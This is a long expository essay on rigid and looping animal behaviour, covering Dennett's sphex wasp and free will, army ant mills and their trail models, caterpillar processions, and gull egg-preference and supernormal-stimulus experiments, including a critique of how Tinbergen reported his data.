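In *Elbow Room* Dennett used the wasp to describe a common worry about free will. The wasp seems to act for good reasons until Fabre moves her cricket. If people are also physical systems, perhaps they only seem free because nobody has found the trick that would reveal that their behaviour is mechanical. The philosopher Richard Double named his 1988 *Analysis* paper, *Fear of Sphexishness*, after this worry, and Keijzer lists it among the works that contain the wasp story.

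Dennett thought the fear exaggerated. Yee (1993), reviewing *Elbow Room*, describes the book's basic thesis as that most of the fuss about free will comes from people summoning bogeymen. Dennett accepted that human behaviour is caused. He held that any physical system is sphexish at bottom, because its parts react only to the physical form of a signal and never directly to its meaning. The wasp's rule is to go underground when a cricket is at the door. This usually fits the meaning of the situation, that the nest needs checking, but it doesn't when she has just checked. On this view, a human brain also works by form alone, but its reactions fit the meaning of things in so many more situations that for practical purposes we can treat people as if they understood.

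So a person differs from a wasp in degree, though the difference is enormous. A person who changes her mind when she hears a good reason is exercising the kind of freedom we want, even if something caused her to do it. Von Bülow, who refers readers to Dennett on this point, likewise sees no conflict between freedom and causation. The most important causes of a deliberate act may be what the person wanted and what she believed would get it.

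The philosopher Howard Robinson objected that a system that reacts only to form has no grasp of meaning, so making it more complicated can't bring it any closer to having one. Dennett's reply depends on the idea that understanding amounts to behaving in ways that make sense when others interpret them as understanding. But interpreting somebody already requires a grasp of meaning, and a critic can fairly ask where the interpreter got that ability. Those who think understanding is just a long enough record of fitting behaviour will side with Dennett here.

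The rigid wasp made this dispute more vivid, but the dispute hardly depends on how the wasp behaves. Even if every *Sphex* took her cricket in after three trials, her nervous system would be just as physical, and anyone who feared being a machine could still fear being a more flexible one.

### Why the story lasted

Keijzer offers two explanations for the story's survival and thinks both may be true. One is that the story suits people with opposite views of the mind. Fabre believed that instinct was quite different from reason, and the wasp's stupid failure seemed to confirm this. Wooldridge and Dennett wanted to show that mechanism could produce apparently intelligent behaviour, and the wasp seemed to support their view as well. If both sides liked the example, neither had much reason to check it.

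His other explanation starts from the way people quickly and involuntarily see some moving shapes as alive or acting on purpose. Keijzer cites a 2003 study by Barrett and Johnson, in which shapes that normally looked alive stopped looking so once the viewers themselves controlled the display. In the cricket test, the experimenter seems to control the wasp completely, and Keijzer suggests that this makes readers stop seeing her as an agent and see her as a mechanism instead. He compares the story's effect to that of a supernormal stimulus, because the story is so much stronger than ordinary information that people find it hard to set aside.

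Keijzer tested neither explanation. The first fits the people he discusses, but he derived it from those same people. The evidence for the second involves shapes on a display rather than a written story about a wasp. An experiment could give some readers the usual story and others a version in which the cricket keeps rolling down a slope with nobody near it. If control is the deciding factor, the first group should see the wasp as less of an agent, although she does the same things in both versions.

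Fabre's own prose only partly fits the idea of a mindless wasp. He wrote that the wasps that broke the loop had discovered his treachery, as if they were opponents with minds. He called those that stayed in it "mulish conservatives", which also suggests a mind, though a stubborn one. Even after forty rounds, he did not describe them as machines.

The story persisted partly because Wooldridge's readers had one source, which named no experimenter, and they quoted it to each other. This can't fully explain its persistence, because some people used the story despite knowing that it had been questioned. In 2007 the philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels used the wasp to illustrate a distinction between two kinds of information. They admitted in a footnote that others had questioned whether her behaviour was rigid, but wrote that the general idea was clear enough even if the example failed.

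Dennett also conceded, in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), that the standard account was oversimplified and that the wasp was not quite as stupid as the legend suggested. "Sphexish" is still used for canned routines that only look intelligent.

The word "sphexish" can still be useful even though Wooldridge's wasp was a bad example, and von Bülow's people are better ones. It is harder to show that any particular animal is sphexish. Some wasps went down again every time Brockmann moved the prey, but that doesn't prove that they failed to notice the repetition. A wasp that escaped the loop might have done so by luck, without noticing it either. Better evidence of noticing would be a wasp whose chance of skipping the visit rose with each failure, and not just because she was tired, since something in her would then be keeping track of the earlier rounds.

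## How does an ant mill form, and what keeps it turning?

Once the ants' scent trail has closed into a ring, they keep renewing the scent that keeps them there, so the mill continues without outside interference. The digger wasp in the cricket test, by contrast, stays in her loop only while somebody keeps moving her prey.

### The mill by the river

The American naturalist William Beebe described the best-known ant mill in 1921. He was working at Kartabo, a research station in what is now Guyana. The ants were *Eciton burchelli*, which AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 16* describes as a big, conspicuous species, abundant in humid lowland forests from Brazil and Peru to southern Mexico.

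A colony had settled near the door of the station's outhouse, in a nest made of the ants' own bodies. Beebe's party attacked it with chemicals and killed about three-quarters of the ants. The survivors still raided a small wasps' nest late that afternoon. That night they were wandering with no common direction.

At six the next morning Beebe saw a broad column of army ants hurrying past the laboratory steps towards the river. He traced it back to the outhouse. Later he followed it the other way, along the sand, through dense undergrowth and a hollow log, up the bank and through light jungle, and came to the outhouse again. He checked several times before he believed that the two ends of the column met, on a fallen log a few feet from where the nest had been.

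The column was six ants wide in many places. Most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae, and many had food, including the young of the wasps they had raided the day before. The beetles and flies that live among army ants went round with them. One fat beetle stopped every few feet to rest, let the ants run over it, and then set off again at their pace.

Heavy rain at noon thinned the column almost to nothing for an hour, but the lines joined up again when the sun came out. The ants were still walking at midnight. By the second morning many had dropped their loads and the whole column had slowed down. Eventually only a single thin line was left. Then one exhausted ant strayed along the beach and confused the ants behind it. Several of them followed its scent instead of the old trail, and what remained of the colony drifted after them into the jungle.

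Beebe did not know whether these ants recovered, and he did not count the dead. The column shrank a great deal, but the missing ants could have either died or lost the trail. He wrote that he found no ant turning aside from the circle, though he could hardly have watched all 1,200 feet of it, much of it in undergrowth, for a day and a night. The poison also killed far more of the colony than the mill could have, since only a quarter of the ants were left to walk in it.

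In the usual story, all the ants circle until they die, but Beebe's mill, the one people most often cite, did not end that way. New Statesman (2013) reported a biologist's account in which foragers cut off from a raid run in a densely packed circle until all of them die of exhaustion. Reasonable Deviations' *Army Ants*, a reader's notes on an article by the biologist Nigel Franks, describes army ants in groups of 100 walking in circles until they die. Small groups may well end like that.

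A group of about a hundred doesn't have to form a mill, either. In Arizona, the psychologist Howard Topoff and his colleagues found the remains of a colony of another army ant, *Neivamyrmex nigrescens*. It had between 100 and 200 mature workers, about 50 newly emerged ones, and no queen. On two successive nights its ants were out on raiding trails that ran up to 50 metres from the nest. They still had a nest and a trail back to it, which the ants in a mill have lost.

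### Other mills, and how fast the ants walk

The entomologist William Morton Wheeler saw a mill in his laboratory, in a species then called *Eciton schmitti*. By his account, the ants circled for nearly two days, until some broke away. In *A unique case of circular milling in ants* (1944), the psychologist T. C. Schneirla compared Wheeler's case with a mill of *Eciton praedator* that formed in the open on Barro Colorado Island, in Panama. The New Statesman's account of dying foragers cites a later book by Schneirla for the deaths.

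Ant mills usually form when a moderate number of ants are separated from the colony and confined to a small area, according to *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants* (Couzin and Franks, 2002). This can happen in a laboratory, or in the field during exceptionally severe rain.

Beebe's mill fits this description badly. Nothing confined the ants to a small area, and they were the whole surviving colony with its young rather than a lost raiding party. The rain came after the circle had formed and nearly broke it up. Mills may be better divided into two kinds, small crowded discs and long columns whose ends have met, because the same explanation may not fit both.

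Beebe measured how fast the loaded ants were walking, 2 to 2¾ inches a second, and calculated from that how long an ant took to complete the circle. He did not time an ant all the way round. People who retell the story usually repeat his result of two and a half hours, but his arithmetic seems to have gone wrong. At 2 inches a second, 1,200 feet takes two hours, and at 2¾ inches a second it takes just under an hour and a half.

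In metric units, the circle was about 366 metres round and the ants walked at 5 to 7 centimetres a second. A lap of two and a half hours would mean an average speed of only 4 centimetres a second. Beebe guessed that the ants had gone round perhaps fifteen times, which would have taken between 22 and 30 hours at the speeds he measured.

All these speeds are low for the species. Couzin and Franks filmed *E. burchelli* on a raiding trail in Panama and took 13 centimetres a second as the speed of an unobstructed ant. Beebe's ants moved at about half that speed even on the first day. Most of them were carrying something, and they had logs and undergrowth to cross, whereas the Panama film covered only 11 centimetres of a main trail.

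The strength of the trail also affects the ants' speed. Franks and other colleagues measured this effect in 1991 using mills, which suit the purpose because the ants stay on one short piece of trail. Speed rose with the amount of scent along an S-shaped curve. The ants were slow on a faint trail and much faster over a middle range, and then their speed levelled off. Ants on a fading trail therefore slow down even if they are not tired.

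### How the trail closes

Most accounts of how a column of ants closes into a loop are reconstructions, because observers usually find the mill already turning. Beebe saw his column after its ends had met, and even Schneirla offered only a "probable initiation" for the mill in Panama.

The most likely explanation is that an ant mill forms when the leading ants of a cut-off column run into the column's own trail. Until then, the leaders have no scent ahead of them and have to search, while the ants behind follow scent that others have just left. Once the column closes into a ring, every ant has a trail to follow, so none is left searching for a way out.

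In Beebe's case the ends met near the old nest. The survivors had wandered there for much of the night and had probably covered the ground in scent. If the front of the column came near the nest again, that scent could have led it back to the start of its own trail. The front would have taken at least an hour and a half to come round, so either the trail lasted that long or ants were still setting out when the first ones returned.

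After the loop has closed, the ants have to keep it going, because scent evaporates. Mathematical models of trail formation usually treat the scent as fading all the time while walking ants put down more. For a ring, the simplest version is one equation. Let *T* be the amount of scent on each centimetre of trail, *N* the number of ants, *L* the length of the ring and *v* the ants' speed. Each ant leaves an amount *q* on every centimetre it walks, and a fraction *λ* of the scent evaporates each second. Then

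d*T*/d*t* = *Nqv*/*L* − *λT*

The first term is the scent that the ants add, and the second is the scent that evaporates. The two balance when *T* = *Nqv*/(*λL*). The length of the ring affects the trail's strength only through *N*/*L*, the number of ants per centimetre, so a large mill can maintain its trail as well as a small one if it has enough ants. Fifty ants on a ring of 50 centimetres would keep up as strong a trail as 36,600 ants on Beebe's 366 metres, if they all walked at the same speed.

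The speed *v*, however, rises with *T* along the S-shaped curve. On a strong trail the ants run faster, pass each spot more often and leave more scent there. If some drop out, the trail weakens, the others slow down, and the trail weakens further. If the curve is steep enough, a ring can have two stable states, one busy and one nearly deserted. It may then survive small losses for a long time and collapse fairly suddenly after one more.

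This sketch leaves out exhaustion, which must have affected Beebe's ants by the second day, but it partly explains what happened when it rained. A downpour washes away scent and scatters ants, which should push a ring towards collapse, and the column did almost disappear. It recovered within about an hour, presumably because enough of the trail remained or enough ants kept walking.

The fading of the trail also helps to explain how the mill ended. Experiments on trail-following have found that how sharply an ant turns depends on the difference between the amounts of scent on its two sides, divided by their sum. Suppose a stray leaves a faint trail beside an old one that is 99 times as strong. The ratio is then 98/100, so an ant between the two trails turns almost as sharply as it can towards the old one. If the old trail has faded until it is only three times as strong, the ratio is 2/4,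 and the ant turns about half as sharply. Ants that would have ignored a stray's trail on the first day could therefore follow one on the second.

An army ant will follow a circular scent trail with no ant ahead of it, although popular accounts often say that ants in a mill have lost the scent and are following one another. Topoff, Lawson and Richards tested this in *Trail Following and Its Development in the Neotropical Army Ant Genus Eciton*. They soaked 300 ants in ether to extract their scent, then let the liquid run onto a disc of filter paper spinning on a record turntable, which drew a circle 63 centimetres in circumference. Each ant they tested entered alone, through a short curved tunnel that pointed it along the trail.

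Many of the ants followed the circle for the full 58 centimetres that the experimenters measured. That is just short of one lap, so we can't tell from these trials how long a lone ant would have kept going. The experimenters mainly wanted to compare mature workers with newly emerged ones, which stay at home during the first raids. In about two-thirds of the comparisons, the young ants were not significantly worse at following the trail or finishing it, but they were always slower. An army ant can evidently follow a circle within days of emerging as an adult, before it has been on a raid.

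### Why all the ants go the same way

Ants in a mill all circle in the same direction. A closed trail doesn't explain this, because scent on the ground can keep an ant on the trail without determining which way it goes. The shared direction is easy to explain for Beebe's ants, which were already walking in a column when its ends met. But ants that an experimenter puts down in a confined space start out facing every way and run about in disorder for a while before they all circle in the same direction.

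Couzin and Franks built a computer model to find out how this happens. Each simulated ant is 0.8 centimetres long and has two antennae, which reach 0.4 centimetres from its head, one 45 degrees to the left and the other 45 degrees to the right. The trail is straight, and its scent is strongest along the middle. At a distance *r* from the middle, the concentration is

*C* = (*Q*/2π*Dt*) exp(−*r*²/4*Dt*)

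Here *Q* is the amount of scent on the trail, *D* is how fast it spreads, and *t* is how long it has been spreading. In the runs that simulate a mill, *t* is fixed at 300 seconds and *D* is 0.01 square centimetres a second. With these values, the concentration falls to half its peak about 2.9 centimetres from the middle of the trail.

Each antenna turns the concentration at its tip into a stimulus between 0 and 1:

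*S* = arctan(100*C*/*C*max)/(π/2)

*C*max is the concentration that saturates the antenna. Under this formula, the ant is very sensitive to faint scent and almost indifferent to differences in strong scent. When *C* is 1% of *C*max, the stimulus is 0.5. Doubling the concentration to 2% raises the stimulus to about 0.7, while an increase from 50% to 51% raises it by less than 0.001.

The ant compares the scent at its two antennae fifty times a second and turns towards the stronger side. In the mill runs it can turn up to 500 degrees a second, or 10 degrees at each step. The model adds small random errors to what the ant senses and to how it turns. Near the middle of the trail, the two antennae receive almost the same scent, so the ant may drift off course. Further out, the difference is larger and the ant turns back, so it follows the trail in a slightly wavy path.

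Too much scent makes this worse, because an ant with saturated antennae cannot tell one side of the trail from the other. In both the model and laboratory experiments with several species, ants follow a trail furthest when the scent concentration is moderate. Real army ants weave very little, and Couzin and Franks think this is because the ants make very small errors in sensing scent.

The rest of the model deals with how ants avoid colliding with each other. If another ant comes within 0.4 centimetres of an ant's centre, or within 1.2 centimetres in a wedge ahead of it, the ant stops responding to scent, slows down and turns away. If several ants are nearby, it adds up the directions that lead away from each of them and turns in the resulting direction. No rule makes an ant follow the one in front or copy its neighbours.

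The experimenters put 50 of these ants on 50 centimetres of trail, at random places and facing either way. They measured how well the ants agreed on a direction with *F*, the size of the sum of the ants' velocities, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If all 50 ran at full speed, 25 each way, the velocities would cancel and *F* would be 0. With 40 going one way and 10 the other it would be 0.6, and with all of them going the same way it would be 1.

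Whether the ants agreed depended mostly on two settings, the speed at which they turned away from each other and the width of the wedge in which they noticed others. Couzin and Franks tried many combinations and averaged 100 runs for each. *F* was high only in the middle of the range.

Simulated ants that turned away slowly caused jams, while those that turned very fast changed direction at every meeting and never ended up going the same way. If the wedge in which they noticed other ants was too narrow, they missed ants coming towards them, and if it was too wide, they kept avoiding ants that would have missed them anyway. With a wedge of 90 degrees and a turning rate of 1,000 degrees a second, all the ants were going the same way within 3,000 steps, or one minute of simulated time.

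Couzin and Franks attribute the direction of the mill to chance: a few more ants happen to be going one way than the other, and that majority grows. Ants in the minority meet more traffic head-on, and after enough meetings they turn round. This makes the majority larger, so going against it becomes even harder.

The majority's advantage depends on an ant needing several head-on meetings to turn round. Suppose 30 ants are going clockwise and 20 anticlockwise. Each meeting involves one ant from each side, so if a single meeting were enough to reverse an ant, both sides would lose ants at the same average rate.

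But suppose an ant reverses only after two meetings in quick succession. Its chance of reversing is then proportional to the square of the number of ants coming towards it. With 20 ants walking anticlockwise and 30 clockwise, the anticlockwise side loses ants in proportion to 20 × 30², or 18,000, and the clockwise side in proportion to 30 × 20², or 12,000. Three ants therefore join the majority for every two that leave it.

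The ants in the model move roughly like this. Two ants running towards each other, each at 13 centimetres a second, close the last 1.2 centimetres between them in about a twentieth of a second. At 1,000 degrees a second, an ant can turn only about 46 degrees in that time, though slowing down gives it a little longer. If it has turned less than a right angle when it starts to follow the scent again, its antennae steer it back to its original direction. If other ants push it past a right angle, the same scent leads it in the opposite direction. An ant that turned several times faster could reverse after one meeting, which would remove the majority's advantage.

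The model cannot explain how the loop forms, because its trail is a loop from the start. The trail is a straight 50 centimetres, but an ant that leaves it on the right comes back on the left, so the trail works like an unrolled circle. The model also cannot explain how ants keep up the trail's scent, because the scent is there from the beginning and never changes, and the simulated ants don't lay any. Explaining either requires the trail-laying models. The model does show that ants with no leader and no common goal can settle on a direction just by keeping out of each other's way.

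### The same rules on a raid

Couzin and Franks think milling probably reflects the way a colony chooses the direction of a raid, rather than a malfunction of some separate system. The colony has to make this choice every time it hunts. Up to 200,000 nearly blind foragers leave the nest in trail systems that can be 20 metres wide and more than 100 metres long, and they may bring back over 30,000 prey items in one raid. The raid has to fit between dawn and dusk because the colony moves to a new nest after dark.

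At the start of a raid, nearly all the ants head away from the nest. It is useful then for them to push oncoming ants into turning round, because this gets a great many ants moving the same way without any ant directing them. They reach new hunting ground if the trail leads out into the forest, but walk in a circle if it leads back to its own beginning.

Later in the day, ants start coming home with prey, and the trail has to carry traffic in both directions. The rule that produced agreement would now hinder this two-way traffic. But ants on a raiding trail also seem to have a sense of direction. When an experimenter turns one around, it soon resumes its original course, whether or not it touches another ant.

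To imitate this, Couzin and Franks made half of their simulated ants prefer going out and half prefer going home. When an ant had to avoid others, it steered by a combination of this preference and the direction away from its neighbours. Traffic flowed best when the two had equal weight. Ants with a weak preference turned round too easily when they met others, while ants with a strong one hardly gave way, and the long collisions held everybody up.

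In the film from Panama, outgoing ants turned aside more sharply than returning ants across 113 meetings between the two. When the simulated ants did the same, they sorted themselves into three lanes, with the returning ants in the middle and the outgoing ants along both edges. Real ants use these lanes too. The returning ants may turn less because they are carrying prey, because natural selection favoured a difference that keeps traffic moving, or both.

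Observers have not found stable two-way traffic in a mill, though it is normal on a raid. Ants that have lost their colony may also lose the sense of direction they have on a raiding trail, or they may keep it but get no help from it. An ant trying to move away from the nest can follow a ring forever without meeting any cue that it has arrived.

The 1991 experiments also suggest that the shape of the traffic depends on the surroundings as well as on the ants. When Franks and his colleagues changed how the prey was spread out in front of *E. burchelli* swarms, the ants began to raid in a pattern more typical of other army ant species. They did not need different rules to do this. Ants returning with prey also lay scent, so moving the prey changes where the ants walk and therefore where the trails form.

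The mill is another result of this kind, but it is bad for the ants. An ant that stays on the scent and gives way to oncoming traffic is behaving as it would during a successful hunt. Couzin and Franks suggest that following the scent so closely is probably useful to army ants, because they rely on it almost entirely to stay with the swarm. In other species, ants that follow the trail less accurately may lose it and find new food.

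### Caterpillars and worms

Other animals also move in circles. Schneirla compared his ants with schools of fish and with processionary caterpillars, which Fabre had made famous. These caterpillars walk in single file, each with its head against the one in front, spinning a thread of silk as they go. In 1896 a procession of them climbed a large garden pot and started along the rim. When the rim was full, Fabre brushed away the caterpillars still climbing and removed the silk that led up the side.

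The caterpillars went round the rim for seven days, with long stops, especially on cold nights. Fabre estimated they made 335 laps of a circle 1.35 metres round. Then some strayed off the rim and left threads down the side of the pot. Others followed, and the caterpillars got back to their nest.

Like the ants, the caterpillars had a leader until their procession became a ring, and then every one was a follower. The procession also ended much as Beebe's mill did, when a few animals left the path and the rest followed their new trail. But the caterpillars did much less to make their loop, because the pot was already round and Fabre cut off the way down. Silk also doesn't evaporate as scent does, so the caterpillars could stop for a whole night and find the path still there in the morning, whereas the ants' trail would fade if they stopped for long enough.

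Mills can also form without any trail. In 2016, Franks and another group of colleagues studied *Symsagittifera roscoffensis*, a small green flatworm that lives on Atlantic beaches. At low densities the worms swam in small groups that moved in the same direction, and as the density rose, these groups turned into circular mills. The researchers compared the real worms with simulated ones that ignored each other, and concluded that the real worms were responding to their neighbours.

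They suggested that this behaviour helps the worms gather into the dense mats that form on sunlit sand. This is a hypothesis, and showing that the worms benefit would require comparing worms that mill with worms that don't. Still, the algae need light, which a worm can get while circling in one sunny place, whereas a colony of army ants has to bring home prey.

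## Do birds really prefer eggs larger than their own?

A wasp or an army ant in trouble keeps doing the same thing, but a bird that picks a giant egg over her own makes only one choice, so the puzzle is what attracts her to it. Herring gulls do tend to prefer larger model eggs, and they preferred at least one artificial egg to real ones. But that egg had other attractive features besides its size, and another gull species rejected close copies of its own eggs every time.

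### The plover, the oystercatcher and the volleyball

The early cases came from two shorebirds. One was the ringed plover, on which Koehler and Zagarus published experiments in 1937. *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull* (Noble and Lehrman, 1940) reports that the plovers accepted spotted eggs in a variety of colours but would not incubate plain ones. So spots matter to a plover, but this result doesn't show whether size does.

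The famous story of a bird preferring an oversized egg is about the oystercatcher, and writers who tell it cite Tinbergen's 1951 account. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, lists the oystercatcher among birds that respond supernormally to certain sizes or colours of egg, along with the herring gull, the greylag goose and the pied flycatcher. Neither her list nor Noble and Lehrman's summary gives the number of birds or trials for these early reports. The reports are a reason to think such preferences exist, but they don't show how strong or common the preferences are.

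Orange Pill Wiki's *The Egg and the Volleyball* gives the popular version, in which an oystercatcher climbs onto a plaster egg the size of a volleyball, spreads its wings over as much of it as it can, and abandons its own eggs. The page credits the experiment to Tinbergen, but a retelling is weak support for such a striking claim. A volleyball is about 21 centimetres across, nearly four times the length of an oystercatcher's egg. When biologists later tested herring gulls systematically, the largest model eggs were twice the normal length. Offering a bird a choice between eggs also can't show that it abandoned its own clutch for good, as the story claims.

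### Two hundred fake eggs

Baerends, whose wasps went down the same hole up to twenty times, also spent years studying gulls. The group that he and his colleague Drent led at Groningen studied them over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974 (Ruwet, 1999, *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*). The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes about two hundred fake eggs that he decorated with different patterns, as well as glass, square and giant eggs. He and his students took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling.

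The group published its work on egg recognition in 1982 as *The Herring Gull and its Egg. Part II*, a monograph of more than 400 pages. In a review, the psychologist Juan Delius (1984) called it a major field study, though not an easy one to read.

Most of the tests used the egg-rolling movement that Lorenz and Tinbergen had studied in the goose. The experimenters offered a gull a pair of models outside her nest and recorded which one she retrieved. A slight difference in the models' positions can decide the result because, as Tinbergen had warned, an animal often responds to whichever model it sees first.

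Distance from the nest matters too. Noble and Lehrman describe experiments by Steinbacher, who moved herring gulls' eggs out of their nests. At 20 centimetres the gulls rolled back four clutches out of seven, but at a metre only four out of 67. Of the other 63, they deserted 34 and accepted 29 where they lay. A gull may therefore be less likely to retrieve a large egg far from the nest than a small one close by.

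The Groningen group chose its pairs by a sequential method, which it called "playing chess with the gulls" because the experimenter picks each pair in response to what the bird has just done, as a chess player answers a move. Such a method saves trials. Ten models make 45 possible pairs, and a gull has only about four weeks before her eggs hatch. An experimenter could instead compare each new model with the one in the middle of the ranking so far, then with the one in the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. This would rank all ten models in at most 25 comparisons. The group's own rules may have been quite different, but any procedure of this kind relies on the gull being consistent, because one careless choice early on can put a model in the wrong half of the ranking permanently.

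Delius found the case for the sequential method convincing, but he thought the monograph didn't explain the procedure well enough for others to use it easily. He also thought its printed test records suggested a good deal of arbitrariness. He added that good ethologists are usually better than standard methods, which compliments the Groningen group but doesn't much help anyone trying to repeat the work.

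### What a gull looks for in an egg

The models ranged from half to twice the length of a normal egg, or from an eighth to eight times its volume if the proportions stay the same. The larger the model, the more likely the gulls were to retrieve it. The gulls also showed a second, weaker preference for the normal size. Baerends and his colleagues, who had watched the birds' behavior during the tests, attributed this preference to fear of the larger models.

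Fear easily explains why a gull might hang back from a very large egg. It would explain a preference for the normal size only if it set in just above that size and then grew more slowly than the attraction. Experience could also produce this preference, since every gull in the colony had been sitting on normal eggs. The monograph supports a role for experience, since gulls that had incubated a peculiar model later preferred to retrieve models like it, unless this conflicted with one of their strong spontaneous preferences.

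Both influences also appear in black-headed gulls, which carry empty eggshells away from their nests. *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull* reports a pilot test with dummy shells, in which gulls that had incubated black eggs responded better to black dummies than other gulls did. It also warns that other tendencies interfere with the removal response, so scores from mass tests don't measure that response alone. The same caution applies to egg-rolling. A gull may leave a giant egg where it is because she finds it unattractive, or because she is attracted to it but also afraid of it.

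Shape mattered less than one might expect. Models that were too broad or too long did slightly worse than well-proportioned ones, unless they were very large. Cylinders and prisms did worse still, but the gulls would still retrieve and sit on them.

The gulls preferred eggs with a green background, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red. Familiarity doesn't explain this order. The most common background colour of real herring gull eggs is close to the brown, yet the gulls preferred green. Blue, which real eggs occasionally have, came fourth. The gulls also preferred speckled eggs, especially when the speckles were dark, small and numerous on a light background. Delius's summary of the monograph shows definite preferences for both colour and speckling, although according to the University of Groningen's page, the gulls aren't interested in colour and don't care much about the dots.

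Earlier tests had found less difference between colours. In Tinbergen's experiments on incubation, herring gulls responded equally to blue, yellow, black and white eggs, but threw red objects out of the nest. When he offered a bright red wooden egg of normal size and shape, the gull repeatedly started to sit down, then stopped and pecked at it. He concluded that the shape triggered sitting and the colour triggered pecking. If the gull managed to settle, she stayed, because she could now feel the egg underneath her and no longer responded to its colour.

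### The model that beat real eggs

When the Groningen group varied size, shape, colour and speckling together, each seemed to add its own contribution to the chance of retrieval. As a formula, the attractiveness *V* of a model would be

*V* = *V*(size) + *V*(shape) + *V*(colour) + *V*(speckling)

As an invented example, suppose that making a model egg 50% longer adds 3 points to its attractiveness, dense speckling adds 2, and a green background instead of a brown one adds 1. A large, plain brown model and a normal-sized, speckled green one would then be equally attractive. An experimenter who knew only that a gull had chosen a large, speckled green egg couldn't tell how much of the choice was due to size.

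Tinbergen called this kind of adding-up the rule of heterogeneous summation. He had seen it in the grayling, a butterfly whose males fly after passing females. A white paper butterfly that glided past attracted few males, but he could make it more attractive by painting it dark or making it flutter, and both worked equally well. He pointed out that under such a rule, a response can still occur when one of its usual cues is missing.

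When the best features were combined in one model egg, the gulls clearly preferred it to real ones. It was larger by half than a normal egg, with normal proportions, a green background and dense, dark speckles. If "larger by half" refers to length, it had nearly three and a half times the volume. This is the best evidence that herring gulls respond to a supernormal egg, but it concerns the whole combination of features, not size alone. The tests between models show that size helps, but not that gulls would choose an otherwise ordinary giant copy over a real egg.

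There is some reason to doubt that it would. The group also made standard models to imitate natural eggs, and the gulls found these less attractive than the eggs they imitated. Delius complained that the monograph didn't adequately explain why. The copies must have lacked something that the gulls could detect and the experimenters couldn't, or had some extra feature that put the gulls off.

This gap makes the success of the large green egg more impressive. If the features add up, and if that model had the same hidden fault as the copies, its extra size and better markings had to make up for the fault before it could match a real egg. But the gap also means that a bird may treat an artificial egg differently just because it is artificial.

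Noble and Lehrman ran into the same problem with laughing gulls. In 1938 they worked from two hides in a colony of over 500 birds at Stone Harbor, New Jersey. For their choice tests, they replaced a gull's nest with two identical artificial nests side by side, with normal eggs in one and different eggs in the other. After the gull chose, they swapped the clutches and let it choose again.

In six tests, gulls could choose between normal eggs and a clutch of plaster eggs that closely matched them in size, colour and pattern. They chose the normal eggs every time. In two other tests, they chose normal gull eggs over the smaller eggs of a clapper rail, a marsh bird, but these tests don't show how they would have responded to larger eggs.

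Yet when Noble and Lehrman swapped the same gulls' dark clutches for pale ones from other nests, the birds incubated them without hesitation. They accepted real eggs of the wrong shade but not plaster eggs of the right shade. Kirkman had found something similar in black-headed gulls, which were disturbed by red wooden eggs but not by real gull eggs of the same size and shape painted red.

Noble and Lehrman suspected texture or some quality of the colour, and could not rule out smell. Birds also see ultraviolet light, so a paint that matches an eggshell to a human eye may not match it to a gull's. Delius made a related criticism of the Groningen work. Baerends and his colleagues had described a large sample of real eggs using standard colour scales, but they didn't compare their models' paints with those scales, so we can't tell exactly how far their green was from the colour of a real egg.

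Noble and Lehrman also pointed out that nobody who works with wild birds can separate what the birds have learned about eggs from what is innate. To do that, an experimenter would need to use gulls breeding for the first time and remove each egg the moment it was laid.

### Red spots and a red rod

Newly hatched gulls have had much less time to learn. A herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip of the lower half, and her chicks peck at the patch until she brings up food. Friedrich Goethe tested this in the 1930s with two stuffed heads, one with a natural bill and one whose patch he had painted yellow. Two chicks he took from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head. Two chicks from an incubator pecked 115 times at the red patch and 32 at the other head.

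Tinbergen thought this proved the effect of the patch beyond doubt, although there were only four chicks. But Goethe had only compared a red patch with no patch, so the chicks might have pecked as eagerly at a patch of any colour that stood out from the yellow. The obvious next step was to try other colours.

Tinbergen did this himself, and writers often cite the result as showing that chicks prefer red. His original data, published in a Dutch magazine in 1948, showed that they pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) report in *Tinbergen revisited* that Tinbergen decided he had made a mistake by showing the chicks the red-patched model more often than any other. He later adjusted the data to allow for this, and described the experiment as though he had shown all the models equally often.

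The correction makes sense if chicks lose interest in a model they keep seeing. Suppose a chick pecks ten times at a red patch when it first sees one, and a fifth fewer times at each showing than at the one before. Over four showings it averages about 7.4 pecks. A black patch that gets nine pecks at its only showing will look more attractive than the red one, although the red patch got ten pecks at its first showing.

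Ten Cate and colleagues made replicas of the models and carried out both the experiment Tinbergen had done and the one he had only described. When they showed red more often than the other colours, red did not rank first, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed all the models equally often, red ranked first and the order of the rest stayed the same. Tinbergen's corrected figures matched the new data reasonably well.

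So Tinbergen was right about the chicks, but he based his claim on an experiment he hadn't done. In a companion paper, whose abstract Machteld (2013) reposted on a blog, ten Cate traces how Tinbergen changed the story over the years and asks whether expectancy bias, the tendency of experimenters to find what they expect, played a part. The early egg reports also call for caution, because when later retellings give only the conclusion, a reader can't check how often the bird saw each egg.

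The replication tested patches on a model bill and did not repeat the experiment that made gull chicks a standard example of supernormal stimuli. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that chicks peck faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near the end than at a parent's bill. Ross-Smith tested the rod on lesser black-backed gull chicks on the island of Flat Holm between 2006 and 2008, and notes that black-headed, laughing and ring-billed gull chicks also respond supernormally, though adults of these species have no red spot on the bill.

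The rod is thinner than a bill, so a supernormal stimulus need not be larger than the natural one in every dimension. It may also trigger slightly different behaviour. Ross-Smith cites a study by Conover and Miller in which chicks made peeping calls at models of a gull's head but were fairly quiet in front of a rod, although they pecked at it vigorously. Conover and Miller concluded that the chicks took the rod for food. If so, a chick that pecks faster at a rod than at a bill isn't treating the rod as a better parent. Ross-Smith also found in her own experiments that inexperienced chicks pecked at many kinds of object and quickly changed their responses with experience.

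### Large squares and large shells

More recent laboratory work has tested size with better controls. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, hatched domestic chicks in darkness and tested them within fourteen hours. Each chick started in the middle of a box with a screen at either end. One screen showed a single square about 11 centimetres wide, and the other showed five squares, each 5 centimetres wide, with the same total area. All the squares moved from side to side for equal times and distances. A chick therefore could not choose the large square just because that screen showed more colour or movement.

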